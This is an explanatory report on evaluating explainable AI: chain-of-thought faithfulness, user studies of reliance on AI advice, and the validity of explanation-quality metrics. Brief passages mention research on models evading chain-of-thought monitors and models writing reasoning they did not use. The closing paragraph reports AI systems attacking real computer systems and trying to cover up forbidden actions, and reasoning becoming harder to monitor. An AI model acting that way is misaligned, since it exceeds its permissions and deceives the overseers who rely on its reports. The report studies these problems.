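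Critics also object to the design itself. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites the argument that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because the hint may work by leading the model to reasoning that the text then sets out correctly. This defence is reasonable for a mathematics question with a sound derivation. It is weak for the loan, because the note is why the bank refused instead of approving, which is what the applicant wants to know.

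A text can also err in the opposite direction, by mentioning a hint that had no effect or describing steps the model did not need. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* refers to experiments on models' activations in which some models settled on an answer early but kept writing out reasoning. A hint test would not detect this, because it checks only for one planted cause.

Sydney Von Arx and Amy Deng of METR, which evaluates AI models, raised a third objection in 2025, arguing that chains of thought can be highly informative even though they are often unfaithful. Following a hint doesn't require a long calculation, so a model can do it without writing anything down. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent* also cites research which found that models struggle to evade monitors on tasks for which they need their chain of thought. On this view, hint tests examine the cases in which the text is least reliable, so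 their results should not be applied to long, difficult tasks.

The scope of that reassurance depends on which tasks still require written reasoning. Lindsey observed that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves more problems without it, which suggests that fewer tasks now require it, but the published hint tests described here used older models.

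## Whether an explanation helps the person who receives it

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still not help the person who reads it. A rejected loan applicant may not understand it, and a loan officer may understand it fully but make no better decisions. Researchers can find out whether an explanation helps only by testing it with people, and the results depend heavily on what they measure.

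### Four things researchers measure

User studies repeatedly use four of DARPA's measures: satisfaction with the explanation, understanding of the model, task performance, and appropriate reliance, which means following the AI's advice only when it is right.

Satisfaction is the easiest to measure, because a questionnaire is much cheaper than an experiment. In the meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), 60 of the 90 studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) distinguishes understanding the explanation from understanding the model. Someone may read a chart of Shapley values correctly and still be unable to predict which applicant a bank's model will refuse next.

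The measures can diverge widely. In a hypothetical case, a loan officer decides 100 applications with advice from an AI system that is correct on 80 of them. Each decision is yes or no, so rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Right advice followed (out of 80) | 72 | 76 |
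| Wrong advice followed (out of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| Decisions that agree with the AI | 80 | 92 |
| Correct decisions | 84 | 80 |

The officer likes the explanations and agrees with the AI more often, but makes four more mistakes. In general, let p be the share of cases in which the AI is right, a the rate at which the person follows right advice and b the rate at which they follow wrong advice. Then:

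accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Explanations improve accuracy only if p times the rise in a is greater than (1 − p) times the rise in b. Here p is 0.8, so the rise in b must be less than four times the rise in a. In the table, a rises by 5 percentage points and b by 40, which is eight times as much, so the explanations do not improve accuracy.

The formula also shows that accuracy can improve without better judgement. If the explanations had only made the officer more compliant, raising both rates by 10 points, accuracy would still have risen from 84 to 90 per cent, because the AI is usually right.

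### Empty explanations

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested whether satisfaction ratings can distinguish useful explanations from empty ones. They asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for hypothetical people to start drawing Social Security, the US state pension. Waiting brings larger monthly payments but fewer of them, and the rules for couples are complicated.

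Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each. One group of 63 got nothing more. A second group also got "placebic" explanations, which sound like explanations but add no information, for example that filing at 70 brings the person in the case the most money in the long run. The third group got "actionable" explanations, which they could apply to other cases. For the same person, the explanation was that someone with a long life ahead should file later to get larger monthly payments. All three groups then took a test of ten new cases without help.

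The average error in the test was 2.52 years with actionable explanations, 3.05 with placebic ones and 2.87 with none. The difference between actionable and placebic explanations was statistically significant, but the difference between actionable explanations and none was not (p = 0.07). The actionable group did earn significantly larger bonuses than either of the other groups. The bonus for an answer fell to zero at an error of four years, so larger errors did not reduce it further. The type of explanation accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in test errors.

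The study's main result is that both groups given explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent. This is less solid than it sounds, because two of the three statements used to measure satisfaction were about enjoying the agent, and the test for equality was only just significant (p = 0.048). When Shymanski and colleagues asked whether the explanations had helped, the ratings favoured the actionable ones, but not clearly enough to show that the two kinds differed or were equally helpful. People who made smaller errors also rated the explanations as more helpful, so a rating may partly reflect how well the person thinks they did.

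### Readable models and large mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether interpretable models help people catch errors. They ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that computed a weighted sum.

In the first experiment, the model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its prediction alone or its weights as well. These four groups saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation could cause differences between them. A fifth group had no model.

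People who saw the weights of the two-input model best predicted its output. They also reported slightly more confidence in it than people with the eight-input black box. But they followed its predictions no more closely, even though people who adjusted the model's predictions did worse on average than the model alone.

The last apartment was deliberately odd, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised its estimate by $700,000. Participants who saw the model's weights could have spotted this, but they corrected the price less than those who saw only the prediction. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

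In the third experiment, 1,000 people first priced every apartment on their own. The researchers measured the weight of advice, which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the gap between their first estimate and the model's. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. Again, people gave the clear two-input model no more weight than the eight-input black box. But this time, those who saw the model's weights were no worse at correcting its price for the trap apartment.

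Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the visible weights had distracted people from the apartment, and that pricing it first had made them look at it. In the fourth experiment, they therefore warned some of the 800 participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the weights again made people worse at correcting the price when they had no warning, but the difference essentially disappeared when they were warned.

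The participants were lay people using one simple model, and loan officers might learn to read a model's weights properly. Although the weights distracted participants pricing a single apartment, they helped the researchers, who were experts looking for a fault. The researchers designed the trap after seeing how much the model added to the price for each bathroom.

### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

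Before 2020, several studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, the AI 87.0 per cent and the two together 74.6 per cent. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often improves their results, but the AI alone would still do better.

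They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was highlighted words or phrases, chosen by LIME or by one of the researchers. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument.

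On the beer reviews, unassisted people were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, more often than either people or the AI alone. Those who also saw LIME's highlighting for the AI's answer reached 88 per cent. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over showing just the AI's answer and confidence in any of the three tasks.

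The average combined two opposite effects. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining only the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people found the AI's mistakes there easy to see. Bansal and colleagues also showed people evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

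More participants found the AI's help useful when it came with the researcher's highlighting in this adaptive format, although their accuracy did not improve. In the beer task, 70 per cent of them found the help useful, against 57 per cent of those who saw only the AI's confidence. For the logic questions, the figures were 63 and 45 per cent. This is a milder form of what happened to the loan officer.

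Newer explanations are more fluent, but the problem has persisted. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model led people to follow its predictions more often. Much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong, and overall accuracy did not meaningfully change.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured the effects of the AI's advice and its explanation separately. The 27 participants answered visual logic puzzles before seeing the AI's answer, after seeing it, and again after seeing an explanation. Accuracy improved with the AI's answer and then levelled off, while confidence rose only with the explanation. This rise in confidence without a rise in accuracy is worrying, though the study was small and people who had already considered the AI's answer may have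 had little left to correct.

Conversation does not automatically solve this problem, which matters for TRR 318's plans. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that explanation interfaces increased people's trust and their sense of having understood, which could partly explain their greater over-reliance on the AI. People who did better on an objective test of how the inputs mattered also made better decisions with the AI. Felt and actual understanding thus had different consequences, and a questionnaire measures only felt understanding.

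### What happens across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 74 papers. Each experiment reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The meta-analysis expresses differences as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

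People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference to either comparison. What mattered more was who was better to begin with:

| Comparison with the better of the two alone | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| People better than the AI | 0.46 |
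| AI better than people | −0.54 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In one experiment they discuss, people classified birds with 81 per cent accuracy and the AI with 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 69 per cent, less than the AI alone. If this pattern holds, better AI will make it harder for a human reviewer to improve on its results, with or without explanations.

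The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, before most current language models. Their results varied greatly, so the average could hide circumstances in which explanations work.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) think they have found one. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, they re-examined the same 74 papers. The typical study was a single session of about 30 tasks, and it gave people no practice and no feedback on whether their decisions were right. Only ten papers included conditions with that feedback.

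Explanations without feedback were associated with clearly worse results than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.31). Explanations with feedback were associated with better results (g = 0.30), although this estimate comes from only 24 results and its margin of error includes zero. The proposed reason, which is sensible, is that an explanation can teach people when the AI is reliable only if they find out how the cases turned out. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and almost never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

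As Berger and colleagues acknowledge, none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those few papers could explain the result. When a study provides both explanations and feedback, good team performance also does not prove that the explanations helped. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every review whether they had been right, and the human-AI teams did just as well without explanations, still beating both people and AI working alone.

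### Where explanations helped

Some experiments did find benefits. In one by Warren and colleagues, people learned to predict whether someone was over the alcohol limit. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) reports that people who trained with counterfactual explanations then got 63.6 per cent of new cases right, compared with 61.4 per cent for those who trained with causal explanations and 59.0 per cent for a control group.

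Kenny and colleagues also describe a study in which 70 healthcare professionals tried to improve a model by editing its training data. One group saw problems in the data, another saw what the model relied on, and a third saw both. The third group improved the model most. Every group received some kind of explanation, so the study doesn't show how much explanations help compared with having none.

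Guided reflection is another promising approach. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which explanations paired with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and helped people predict diabetes more accurately. The review procedure that Dodge and colleagues borrowed from the US Army worked similarly, because users had to decide what the AI should do before they saw what it did.

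In all these cases, people had to use the content of the explanation. Participants in the alcohol and pension studies had to apply what they had learned to new cases, and the healthcare professionals had to decide which data to change. Someone who only has to accept or reject an answer can skip the explanation and treat its presence as a sign of competence. This account fits the results, but nobody has tested it by keeping the task and explanations the same and varying whether people have to use the explanations or only accept or reject an answer.

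Whether an explanation helps also depends on which outcome is measured. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), counterfactuals that gave a range of values, rather than a single value, led people to follow the AI more than they did with no explanation. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid important inputs. Following more advice helps only if the additional advice is right. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which, when the AI was wrong, people performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

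### Three levels of evaluation

A trial with doctors or loan officers is expensive, so most developers will want to try something simpler first. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divides evaluations into three levels.

| Level | Who takes part, and in what | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts do the real task or part of it | Whether explanations improve the work they are for | Whether the result carries over to other work |
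| Human-grounded | Lay people do a simplified task | Which explanations people can follow and use | Whether experts would benefit in practice |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody; a formula scores the explanation | Whether it has a property such as brevity | Whether that property helps anyone |

At the first level, the researchers would compare doctors' diagnoses with and without the explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend a comparison with explanations written by people, to show how much a good explanation could help.

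Their examples for the second level include asking people to choose the better of two explanations, to predict the model's output, and to say what would have to change for that output to be different. The last task would suit the refused applicant, who could try to say what level of debt the bank would accept. The experiments on apartment prices and reviews also belong to this level.

The faithfulness tests in the previous section belong to the third level. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such tests most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the property being tested matters. They also accept these tests when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

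The scheme's weak point is that each level is useful only if its results predict those at the level above. The apartment experiments show that even two reasonable tasks at the same level can give conflicting results. People predicted the output of the clear two-input model most accurately, but seeing its weights made them worse at catching its large mistake. A developer who ran only the prediction task would have chosen the wrong display for someone who has to catch errors.

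Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed to find the links by filling in a large table, with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and the measured benefit in each cell. Researchers could then look for groups of tasks that need similar explanations, for example because their users have only seconds to decide. They admitted that this would be expensive because every cell requires a trial in a real application.

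### Language models in place of people

Researchers use language models to get human-like responses more cheaply, either by having the models rate explanations or by having them do the participants' task.

Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) took the first approach in *XAI-ARENA*. They trained four types of model on artificial and real data and produced explanations with five methods, including LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals. GPT-5.4 then rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, such as clarity, faithfulness and actionability (how far it helps someone take the right next step). They prompted it to answer as a machine learning developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. This produced 17,252 sets of ratings.

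Clarity received the highest average rating (5.70) and actionability the lowest (2.89). Shapley values led on faithfulness and counterfactuals on actionability. GPT-5.4 generally gave lower ratings when answering as an end user. The prompt described that user as someone with no technical background who just wants a simple explanation, so the lower ratings may reflect that description more than how real users would react.

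To check the ratings, the researchers asked 48 people to rate explanations from a single case, a prediction of whether a customer would leave a telephone company. They compared the average human and GPT-5.4 ratings of four text explanations on each of the eight qualities. The rank correlation across these 32 pairs was 0.693.

That correlation is less reassuring than it looks, because it mixes differences between explanations with differences between questions. If people and GPT-5.4 both give high marks for clarity and low marks for actionability, the correlation will be high even if they disagree about which explanation is clearest. The correlations for single qualities avoid this problem. They range from 1.0 for simplicity and transparency to 0.2 for trust calibration and −0.894 for actionability. GPT-5.4 therefore ranked the explanations in almost the opposite order to people on actionability,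 the quality that matters most to a refused applicant. But with only four explanations, two random rankings without ties will match perfectly one time in 24, so neither the high nor the low correlations are firm evidence.

A more basic problem with the faithfulness ratings is that nobody can judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, as Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out, and neither can a language model. GPT-5.4's ratings had almost no relation to a test that removes the top-ranked inputs and measures the change in output (−0.127). The prompt also named the explanation method, which accounted for about 87 per cent of the variation in the ratings, so GPT-5.4 may have been rating each method's reputation.

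Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend using their system to screen explanations before human studies, not to replace those studies. Even perfect agreement with human ratings would not be enough to identify useful explanations. The pension study's participants were as satisfied with the agent that gave empty explanations as with the one that gave useful ones, so a judge that matched their ratings would also score the two agents equally.

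Having the language model do the task avoids this problem, because the researchers can score its answers. *ConSim* (2025) measures how well a language model predicts another model's outputs when given concept-based explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024), Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues repeated a study of counterfactual and causal explanations with seven language models in place of the human participants. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, but some matched people better than others.

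Kenny and colleagues extended this to five earlier studies and 14 models. They expect a model to put the explanations in the same order as people do, but not to match people's scores. This works if the gap between the model's scores and people's is similar for each type of explanation. In the alcohol study, people scored 2.2 points higher with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones. A language model that scored 10 points above people with both types would preserve that order, but one that scored 10 points above them with counterfactual explanations and 13 with causal ones would reverse it. The method is therefore least reliable when the real differences are small, as they often are in this field.

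In their version of the healthcare study, 12 of the 14 models produced rankings that correlated positively with the human ranking. But there were only three types of explanation to rank, so a random order would correlate positively half the time, and the margin of error excluded zero for only five models.

Language models also differ from people in ways that matter here. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) cites earlier work in which simulated participants gave unrealistically accurate answers, and other work showing that relying on persona descriptions is fragile. If visible weights harm people by overloading their attention, a simulation using a language model that processes every number without tiring could fail to reproduce the harm at all.

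Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners for *ExCritique*. The five from large technology companies said that automated judges were already almost always the default for evaluating open-ended text, because human ratings took too long. Interviewees also found the scores hard to interpret, and one described checking only a sample of the outputs as "not very satisfactory". One academic has people rate a small part of the data and compares their ratings with the automated scores before relying on those scores for the rest.

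## Why there is no agreed measure of explanation quality

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of the field, found more than 400 metrics for explanation quality in 362 sources. Many were small variations on one another, and the review merged them into 41. Before relying on a metric, a developer would want evidence that explanations with high scores are better than those with low scores. Such evidence could be that the metric agrees with a known right answer, agrees with other metrics, or predicts success on a real task. All of this evidence is hard to get, partly because "better" can mean several things.

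### Twelve kinds of quality

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, argue that explainability is a matter of degree. They grouped the qualities that earlier authors had wanted from explanations into twelve properties.

| Property | What a good explanation does |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Matches what the model does |
| Completeness | Covers as much of the model's behaviour as possible |
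| Consistency | Stays the same when the input is the same |
| Continuity | Changes little when the input changes little |
| Contrastivity | Shows why the model gave this output and not another |
| Covariate complexity | Uses concepts people understand, combined in simple ways |
| Compactness | Is short |
| Composition | Has a clear format and structure |
| Confidence | States how certain the model or the explanation is |
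| Context | Suits the user's needs and expertise |
| Coherence | Fits what people already know and believe |
| Controllability | Lets the user influence it |

Correctness is another name for faithfulness, and coherence is another name for plausibility. Some of the properties conflict. A list of every calculation in a loan model would be complete but not compact. When a model has learned something false, a correct explanation will look wrong. An accurate account of the pneumonia model would include its finding that asthma lowers a patient's risk, which few doctors would find coherent. A single quality score would have to weigh the properties against each other, and the right weights depend on the reader. A developer looking for faults wants to see the odd result about asthma, however long the explanation is, while someone refused a loan may need only two sentences.

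Even a single property can be controversial. Some authors cited by Nauta and colleagues take consistency to mean that two models that give the same output for every input should get the same explanation. That would suit an applicant, who is affected only by the output, but not researchers in mechanistic interpretability, because two networks can reach the same output by different steps.

Nauta and colleagues also examined 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020. One in three offered no evidence except examples that looked convincing, and one in five tested the method with users. Examples are weak evidence because a reader cannot tell from them whether a mistake lies in the model or in the explanation. If a heatmap highlights the watermark on a photograph of a horse, nobody can tell from the heatmap alone whether the model relies on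 the watermark or the heatmap is wrong.

### Checking metrics against a known answer

The most direct way to test a metric is to use it to score an explanation known to be correct and check that the score is perfect. Nobody has such an explanation for a black box, so in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) used decision trees, whose logic anyone can inspect.

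The researchers trained one tree on each of two sets of 52,000 artificial pictures of circles, squares and crosses. One set had black backgrounds and the other had varied textures. Each tree had to calculate a number that depended on how many shapes of each kind a picture contained. To explain an output, the researchers listed the pixels the tree had checked to reach it and weighted each pixel by a standard measure of how well that check had sorted the training pictures. They then applied four published faithfulness metrics, all of which alter parts of the picture and compare the change in output with the explanation's scores.

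Miró-Nicolau and colleagues expected every metric to give a perfect score, because the explanations came from the decision trees themselves. None gave one, and the best was off by 30 per cent. They concluded that current metrics are not reliable enough for real use.

That conclusion holds only if the explanations were perfect, which is doubtful. The listed pixels are the ones the tree used, but their weights reflect how useful they were across the training data, not how much they affected the output for one picture. The way a metric removes pixels can also distort the result. A tree may check that a pixel is black, meaning that no shape covers it. If the metric removes pixels by painting them black, that pixel and the output stay the same, so the pixel looks unimportant even though the tree used it.

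A correct explanation can get an imperfect score even when the decision follows a simple rule. Suppose a bank refuses everyone who owes more than £10,000 and earns less than £34,000. The applicant in the earlier example, who owes £18,000 and earns £24,000, meets both conditions. A fair explanation would give debt and income an importance of 0.5 each and credit history 0. One type of metric removes different sets of inputs and calculates the correlation between the total importance of the inputs removed and the change in the output. Here the output is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval.

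| Inputs replaced with typical values | Importance removed | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| None, or history only | 0 | 0 |
| Income, with or without history | 0.5 | 1 |
| Debt, with or without history | 0.5 | 1 |
| Income and debt, with or without history | 1 | 1 |

The correlation is 0.82 instead of 1. Replacing either income or debt is enough to reverse the refusal, so replacing the second adds nothing, but the metric is designed for effects that add up. Some of the 30 per cent error may therefore come from a mismatch between the metrics' assumptions and the way decision trees work. A developer cannot take a score of 0.82 to mean that an explanation is 82 per cent faithful.

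Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe two attempts by other researchers to test metrics against conditions that any sound metric should meet. Tomsett and colleagues applied three sanity checks to two metrics and judged both unreliable. Hedström and colleagues scored ten metrics and found that pixel flipping was the best, though still imperfect. It alters pixels one at a time, starting with the most important. The two teams chose different conditions, so anyone using their results to pick a metric must first decide whose conditions are right.

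*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) compares evaluating explanations to evaluating clustering, in which an algorithm sorts data into groups and nobody has the correct grouping to check the result against. The paper sets constraints in advance that determine the right explanation, then compares each method's explanation with it. It does this for single outputs from tabular data, such as loan applications, and for time series, where researchers had few reliable right answers before.

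Testing on artificial cases works only if the right answer describes the model and not just the data. In Hooker and colleagues' artificial example, the original model also relied on the "uninformative" inputs, so a test based on the data alone would have penalised accurate explanations. Results from artificial cases may also not carry over to other models. A metric that works for a decision tree that checks a few pixels could fail for a language model with billions of weights.

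### Checking metrics against one another

When no right answer is available, researchers can still check whether different metrics agree. *DocXEval* (2026) did this for models that interpret documents, comparing how several faithfulness metrics ranked the same explanation methods. One metric had rank correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with others, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Two metrics showed no correlation with any of the rest. Those two also did not reliably distinguish between the explanation methods, which suggests that their scores were mostly noise rather than a measure of an aspect of quality that the other metrics miss.

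Agreement between metrics would not prove much either. Most faithfulness metrics alter the input and measure how the output changes, so they can share the same flaw, such as testing the model on unnatural inputs. Disagreement can also be legitimate, as it was between comprehensiveness and sufficiency in the loan example. Agreement is most informative when two metrics are meant to measure the same property in different ways.

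*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes a standard form to accompany every metric. The form would list the property the metric is meant to measure, the models and data it was tested on, the evidence that it is stable, and its correlation with related metrics. If metrics give conflicting results for the same explanation, researchers would have to state which property they prioritized for the intended use, and why. Readers could then see whether two metrics should be expected to give similar results, though the form would not resolve conflicts between them.

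### Checking metrics against a real task

The most useful evidence for a metric would be that explanations with higher scores help people do their work better. Researchers would need to test many explanations with different scores on people who do that work. The result would apply only to similar work, so a metric that predicts which explanations help radiologists may not do so for loan officers.

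Cheaper user studies can mislead. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue that beating a system that gives no explanation is too easy a test, because even empty explanations can satisfy users. Nauta and colleagues list further objections from the literature. Other researchers can rarely replicate user studies, and participants tend to favour simple explanations that match their expectations, which penalises methods that reflect the model more closely. Changing a method's settings can also produce thousands of different explanations, too many to test with people.

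Some developers trust a metric because it agrees with their own opinion. One practitioner told Hossain and colleagues, "if the score is aligned with my judgment, then I trust it". That is reasonable for finding obvious faults in a metric, but it makes plausibility the standard again. Hossain and colleagues also show how a metric can be wrong. One of the scores they use turns each claim in an explanation of a picture into a question, has a second model answer it from the picture, and calculates the share of "yes" answers. If the second model wrongly answers "no", a true claim lowers the score. They built a tool that displays the evidence behind each score, and 16 researchers and practitioners identified more possible problems when using it than when using a spreadsheet.

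From July 2021 to June 2025, one project at TRR 318, the centre that studies explanation as a conversation, tried to work out what makes an explanation good by looking at whether it succeeded. According to L3S's *Towards a Framework for Assessing Explanation Quality*, the project counted an explanation as successful if the recipient reached the intended understanding. It then looked for features of language and interaction that successful explanations share, aiming to produce a first theory of explanation quality. Such a theory could provide scores grounded in people's understanding, but some features of success may apply only in one setting, as the researchers acknowledged in their project plan.

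### Two surveys of the field

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that there are no agreed measures because researchers developed methods before deciding what explanations should achieve. They draw on two surveys, one of which covers 617 conference papers.

| What the paper claims to do | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Propose a new explanation method | 77% |
| Test faithfulness | 56% |
| Propose a new metric | 17% |
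| Give a formal definition of explainability or interpretability | 11% |
| Include a user study | 11% |

More papers proposed a metric than tested explanations on people, which helps explain why the field has 400 metrics but little evidence about which ones work.

The percentages are approximate because they come from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. It recorded what the papers claimed and did not assess whether their experiments were sound. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88 per cent), but with such a small sample the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 96 per cent. Errors matter most for the rarer features. If the model had wrongly credited 5 per cent of all papers with a user study, nearly half of the reported 11 per cent would be mistaken.

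The low share of user studies also reflects machine-learning research more than explainability research as a whole, because Moshkovitz and colleagues left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where such studies are more common. When they applied the same procedure to two conferences from 2025, the share was about 19 per cent at the computer vision conference and 20 per cent at the language-processing conference. These figures are close to the one in five that Nauta and colleagues found for earlier years, so the 11 per cent is not good evidence of a decline.

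The other survey covered 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc explanations. Of these, 44.1 per cent said they had not known how to check an explanation's quality, and the same share had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. To judge whether explanations were correct, 44.1 per cent had compared them with expert knowledge, 35.3 per cent had used a quantitative metric and 11.8 per cent had run a user study. Another 23.5 per cent had not checked, and most of these assumed the explanations were correct because they matched their expectations.

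Yet 26 of the 34 respondents (76.5 per cent) said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Since 15 had not known how to check quality, at least seven people must belong to both groups. They may have been right about the benefit, because a developer can follow a poor explanation to a suspicious part of the data and find a real error there. But they may have been wrong, as Moshkovitz and colleagues cite earlier research in which data scientists were enthusiastic about explanation tools that they misunderstood. The survey asked for opinions and did not measure results, so it cannot show which is more common.

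People who had found explanations useful may also have been more willing to answer. The survey is meant to describe practice, but 70.6 per cent of the 34 respondents worked at universities and only six worked in industry. Moshkovitz and colleagues state that practitioners ignore metrics because nobody has proved them relevant to real work. The survey included no question about this, and some respondents may not have known that the metrics existed.

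### Proposed remedies

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to begin by stating what they are explaining, to whom and for what purpose. They consider counterfactual explanations a good example, because anyone can test whether a proposed change alters the output and search for a smaller change that does the same. LIME is less well defined. Its user has to decide how close the altered copies of the input should be to the original, but it is unclear what feature of the explanation this choice is meant to control. A precise goal does not guarantee a useful explanation. "If you were ten years younger, we would have granted the loan" may be a correct counterfactual, but the applicant cannot act on it because they cannot change their age.

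They also call for "gold standard" benchmarks and ask what the ImageNet of explainability would be. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. People could label the photographs by looking at them. Nobody can see a model's reasons that way, so a benchmark for explanations would probably need planted answers, which have the difficulties described above.

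Task-grounded objective evaluation is the proposal that deals most directly with metrics. Developers would treat a metric as a hypothesis about a particular task and test it on people before relying on it. Suppose a bank suspects that shorter explanations help loan officers notice bad advice. It could give officers explanations of different lengths and count the mistakes they catch. If shorter explanations help, the bank can use length to score future explanations to loan officers automatically, but not explanations to applicants.

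This would cost much less than testing every explanation on people, though the bank would still need an experiment for each task. A high score could also stop being a sign of a helpful explanation once developers start to aim for it. For example, the one-word explanation "debt" would be very short, but the original experiment would not have shown that it helps.

Finally, Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a checklist for papers on explainability:

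1. Does the paper define its goal precisely, including who will use the explanation and how?
2. Could an experiment prove its main claim wrong?
3. Does it test faithfulness in a way that suits the goal?
4. Does it describe a concrete real-world use?
5. Does it test the explanation on people in that setting or, if that is impossible, with a metric validated for the task?

They accept that a single paper may not meet all five criteria, but point to existing research that meets each one. The checklist would make clear what each paper had measured, and would penalise vague claims that a method "helps trust", which no experiment could refute. It would not produce a common measure of quality, since two papers could pass it with different goals and different tests.

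### Should foundations or methods come first?

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to give developing methods a lower priority, but not to stop. They also discuss the opposing view that methods should come first. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, developed in that order. Researchers found designs that worked, and theorists are still trying to explain why. New methods also give practitioners something to use now. And if current methods are badly flawed, it may be better to discard them than to build a theory around them.

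They reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, because researchers could count how many more pictures a new network labelled correctly. Explainability has no such measure, so they expect more methods to add to the confusion. They also say that foundations could be clear goals and rigorous tests, which would apply to future methods too, and need not be theorems about today's methods.

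The reply is persuasive for methods that promise to make AI understandable in general. It is weaker for a team that picks a problem with a measurable result, because the problem provides the signal. Two leading interpretability teams have moved in this direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's team reports that it has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to solving specific safety problems, and that it measures its progress with experiments. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda recommends proxy tasks, which stand in for a larger safety problem and which researchers can test on today's models.

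Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team now gives more weight to research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to find out why. Another is the concern that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey cites the evidence from Claude and an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had also proved difficult, while methods that translate internal activity into text were making progress. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such methods, but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

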